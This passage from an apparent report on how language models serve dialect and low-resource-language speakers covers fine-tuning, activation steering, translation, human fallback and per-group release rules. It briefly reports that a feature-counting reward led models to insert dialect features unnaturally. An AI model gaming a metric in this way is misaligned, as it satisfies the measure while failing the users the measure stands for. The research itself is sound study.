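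The first two stages accounted for most of the change in test scores. The table shows accuracy on language-understanding tasks in standard English and African American English, before training and after the ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Standard, before | Standard, after | Dialect, before | Dialect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
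| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 |

The gap between standard English and African American English narrowed in all three models, but only Qwen became much better at African American English. Llama's gap narrowed mostly because it got worse at standard English, and Gemma got worse at both. Judged by the gap alone, all three would look like successes. African American English was not one of the three varieties the training targeted, so these scores measure how well the training carries over to another dialect.

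The last stage barely changed the test scores but changed how the models wrote. One reward method produced the most dialect features by an automatic count, but people and an AI judge chose its Llama answers as the most dialectal less often than the other methods' answers. One of its Qwen answers, for example, uses "me core values" in an otherwise formal sentence about advice. Counting features evidently rewards a model for inserting them, whether or not a speaker would use them there.

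Fine-tuning on dialect answers worked better for two of the varieties. Leaving out ties, people judged the fine-tuned Llama more dialectal than the standard version in 84 percent of comparisons for Indian English and 87 percent for Northern British English, but 48 percent for Australian English. Each variety had only two judges, and they often disagreed. A developer would also have to repeat the work for each variety and know which one a user wants.

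*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) changes a model's behavior without retraining it. The study gave six open models the start of a tweet in African American English and asked them to choose between two continuations, one in the dialect and one in standard English. They chose the dialect only 30 to 44 percent of the time in the final test set. The researchers then used activation steering, which adds a correction to the numbers that represent the text inside the model:

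new state = old state + β × w × v

For each layer of the model, the direction v is the average difference between the model's internal states for the dialect and standard versions of a text, taken over 7,000 pairs with the same meaning. The weight w depends on how much the layer affects the choice of dialect, and β sets the overall strength. The method steers only the four most influential layers, found by scrambling the dialect words in the input and then restoring one layer at a time.

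Steering raised the share of dialect choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50 and 66 percent. The models still chose standard continuations after standard text about as often as before, and their scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points. One model, Phi-3, became noticeably worse at predicting standard English. In a blind comparison, three native speakers on the research team judged the steered text a better match for the dialect 73 percent of the time and the original text 10 percent of the time.

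The study didn't test whether models that match a user's dialect also give correct answers. Its closest evidence is that steering made models treat the two versions of a text more alike. Phi-4 assigned both versions the same sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) in 86 percent of cases, up from 74 percent. That could help a company that uses a model to sort complaints.

Speakers of African American English have rated chatbots lower for using more of the dialect, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites a study in which Black users wanted to choose when a model uses it. The case for steering is strongest in editing, because a user who asks for help with a story shouldn't get it back in a different dialect. This kind of steering requires access to a model's internal states, so outsiders can't do it with a closed model.

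### Fixes at the time of use

A company that can't retrain its model can translate requests into English instead. This often helps, though how much depends on the model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), machine translation raised a Llama model's accuracy on Romanian claims from 17.9 to 50.5 percent, closing about half of the gap with its 80 percent accuracy in English. A Qwen model improved only from 34.2 to 42.6 percent. On Greek claims, Llama gained 39 percentage points and Qwen gained 4.

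Those tests didn't require the model to write back in the user's language. If it must, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

chance = a × e × b

where a is the chance that the first translation preserves the question, e is the model's accuracy in English, and b is the chance that the second translation preserves the answer. If the translations each succeed 95 percent of the time and the model is 90 percent accurate in English, the user gets a correct answer 81 percent of the time. That is barely better than an assistant that is right 80 percent of the time in Tigrinya. If each translation succeeds only 90 percent of the time, the result falls to 73 percent and the company should leave the request alone.

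The second translation is often harder. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) found that models asked to translate from English sometimes failed to write in the intended language or script. Giving them a translation in a related language as a guide made this less likely. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), dedicated translation systems still do better than language models for low-resource languages but often translate idioms word for word.

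Translating a user's message into English can introduce dangerous errors. In an example from a Gates Foundation report, a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her water has broken, which a model could translate as "thrown away water". A clinic's assistant might then miss that she is in labor, and she would never see the English sentence. Translation can also lose local information. The leading closed models answered region-specific exam questions better in the original language, so it may be safer to send the model both versions, although the company pays for the extra tokens and the user waits longer.

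Rewriting a dialect request in standard English has similar risks. A program that changes "my husband be working nights" to "my husband is working tonight" loses the sense of a regular habit, which could change the advice a woman gets about a benefit that depends on regular hours. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also objects that this approach erases the dialect and leaves the model's bias against it in place. Asking users to rewrite their own requests avoids some errors but gives them extra work because of how they write.

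An assistant can instead ask what the user meant. This is worthwhile when

chance of misreading the request × cost of a wrong answer > cost of asking

A one-minute clarifying question is worth asking to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing a $200 benefit, but probably not to avoid the same chance of a disappointing poem. If the assistant asks one after 30 percent of Tigrinya requests and 5 percent of English ones, however, users spend 300 minutes answering per thousand Tigrinya requests and 50 minutes per thousand English requests. This turns the accuracy gap into a time gap, which an investigator should also report. A clarifying question also can't help if the model understood the request but doesn't know the answer.

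In that case the assistant should hand over to a person. Suppose it would get 200 of 1,000 Tigrinya questions wrong, and staff at the benefit office can answer 200 of the 1,000 at ten minutes each, or about 33 hours in total. Choosing those questions at random would catch only about 40 of the errors. An assistant that can flag its weak answers might catch 140 in the same staff time, so this ability is worth testing in each language. The person who takes over must also speak Tigrinya and reply before the claim lapses. US law already requires health programs to use a qualified human reviewer for some medical translations.

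### One general model or several regional ones

A smaller model built for one region can be cheaper to run, and local organizations can control its data and updates. However, a general model has usually learned more about other subjects. A fair comparison requires questions that local people wrote, because a translated exam favors the general model.

Whether a regional or a general model is the better choice depends on what people ask. Suppose a regional model answers 85 percent of local questions and 60 percent of other questions correctly, while a general model answers 70 and 90 percent. The regional model is 15 points more accurate on local questions and 30 points less accurate on the rest, so it gives more correct answers overall only if more than two-thirds of the questions are local. A company that can tell the two kinds apart could send each question to the better model, but it would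 have to maintain both.

In the medical and Southeast Asian benchmarks, the best closed models did far better in low-resource languages than smaller open ones. This is discouraging for small models but not conclusive, because most of the open models tested were not built for those languages.

For a small language, a regional developer is nearly always better off adapting an existing multilingual model than training one from scratch. Longpre and colleagues compared training a two-billion-parameter model from scratch in one language with further training of a multilingual model. The multilingual model was ahead until training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A developer with one billion tokens of text would have to repeat it at least 144 times to reach that range. However, the adapted model keeps the original's tokenizer and perhaps some of its gaps.

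### A release procedure

Whichever remedies a company chooses, it needs a rule, set before the test, for deciding whether each group's service is good enough to release.

Suppose a company requires its assistant to answer at least 80 percent of questions about unemployment benefits correctly. It writes 400 questions with speakers of each language and releases the assistant to a group only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for that group's accuracy is above 80 percent. It also names a fallback for any group that falls short.

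| Group | Accuracy | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 90 to 96 | Release |
| Spanish | 86% | 83 to 89 | Release, and explain the gap with English |
| Amharic | 82% | 78 to 86 | A person checks dates and amounts until a larger test settles the result |
| Tigrinya | 70% | 66 to 74 | A staffed Tigrinya phone line answers benefit questions |

Each fallback needs someone responsible for it, a budget and a maximum waiting time, because telling users to "seek professional help" gives them nobody to call. The company should publish which languages it tested as well as which it supports, because otherwise it could avoid a bad result by not testing a language it supports.

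Reporting results by group raises a privacy objection, since a company might start recording its users' race, disability or schooling. To avoid this, it can pay volunteers from each group to write and judge test requests, keep their details separate from customer accounts and publish only totals. However, volunteers may not write like ordinary users, so the test can miss problems that appear only in real conversations. Guessing users' identities from their messages would be worse than asking, and Painter and colleagues warn that people could misuse dialect-sensitive models to do this.

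The company should repeat the test after every update to the model, the translation system or the assistant's instructions. New versions can make service worse for some groups, as GPT-6 Luna did for website tasks in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. Keeping some test questions private makes it less likely that a new model has trained on them.

Using the same questions each time also makes a decline easier to detect. Suppose the new version gets 30 Spanish questions wrong that the old one got right, and 14 right that the old one got wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2 percent of the time. Spanish accuracy falls from 86 to 82 percent, and the lower end of its interval is now 78. Under the company's rule, Spanish speakers should keep the old version or get a fallback until the company fixes the new one.
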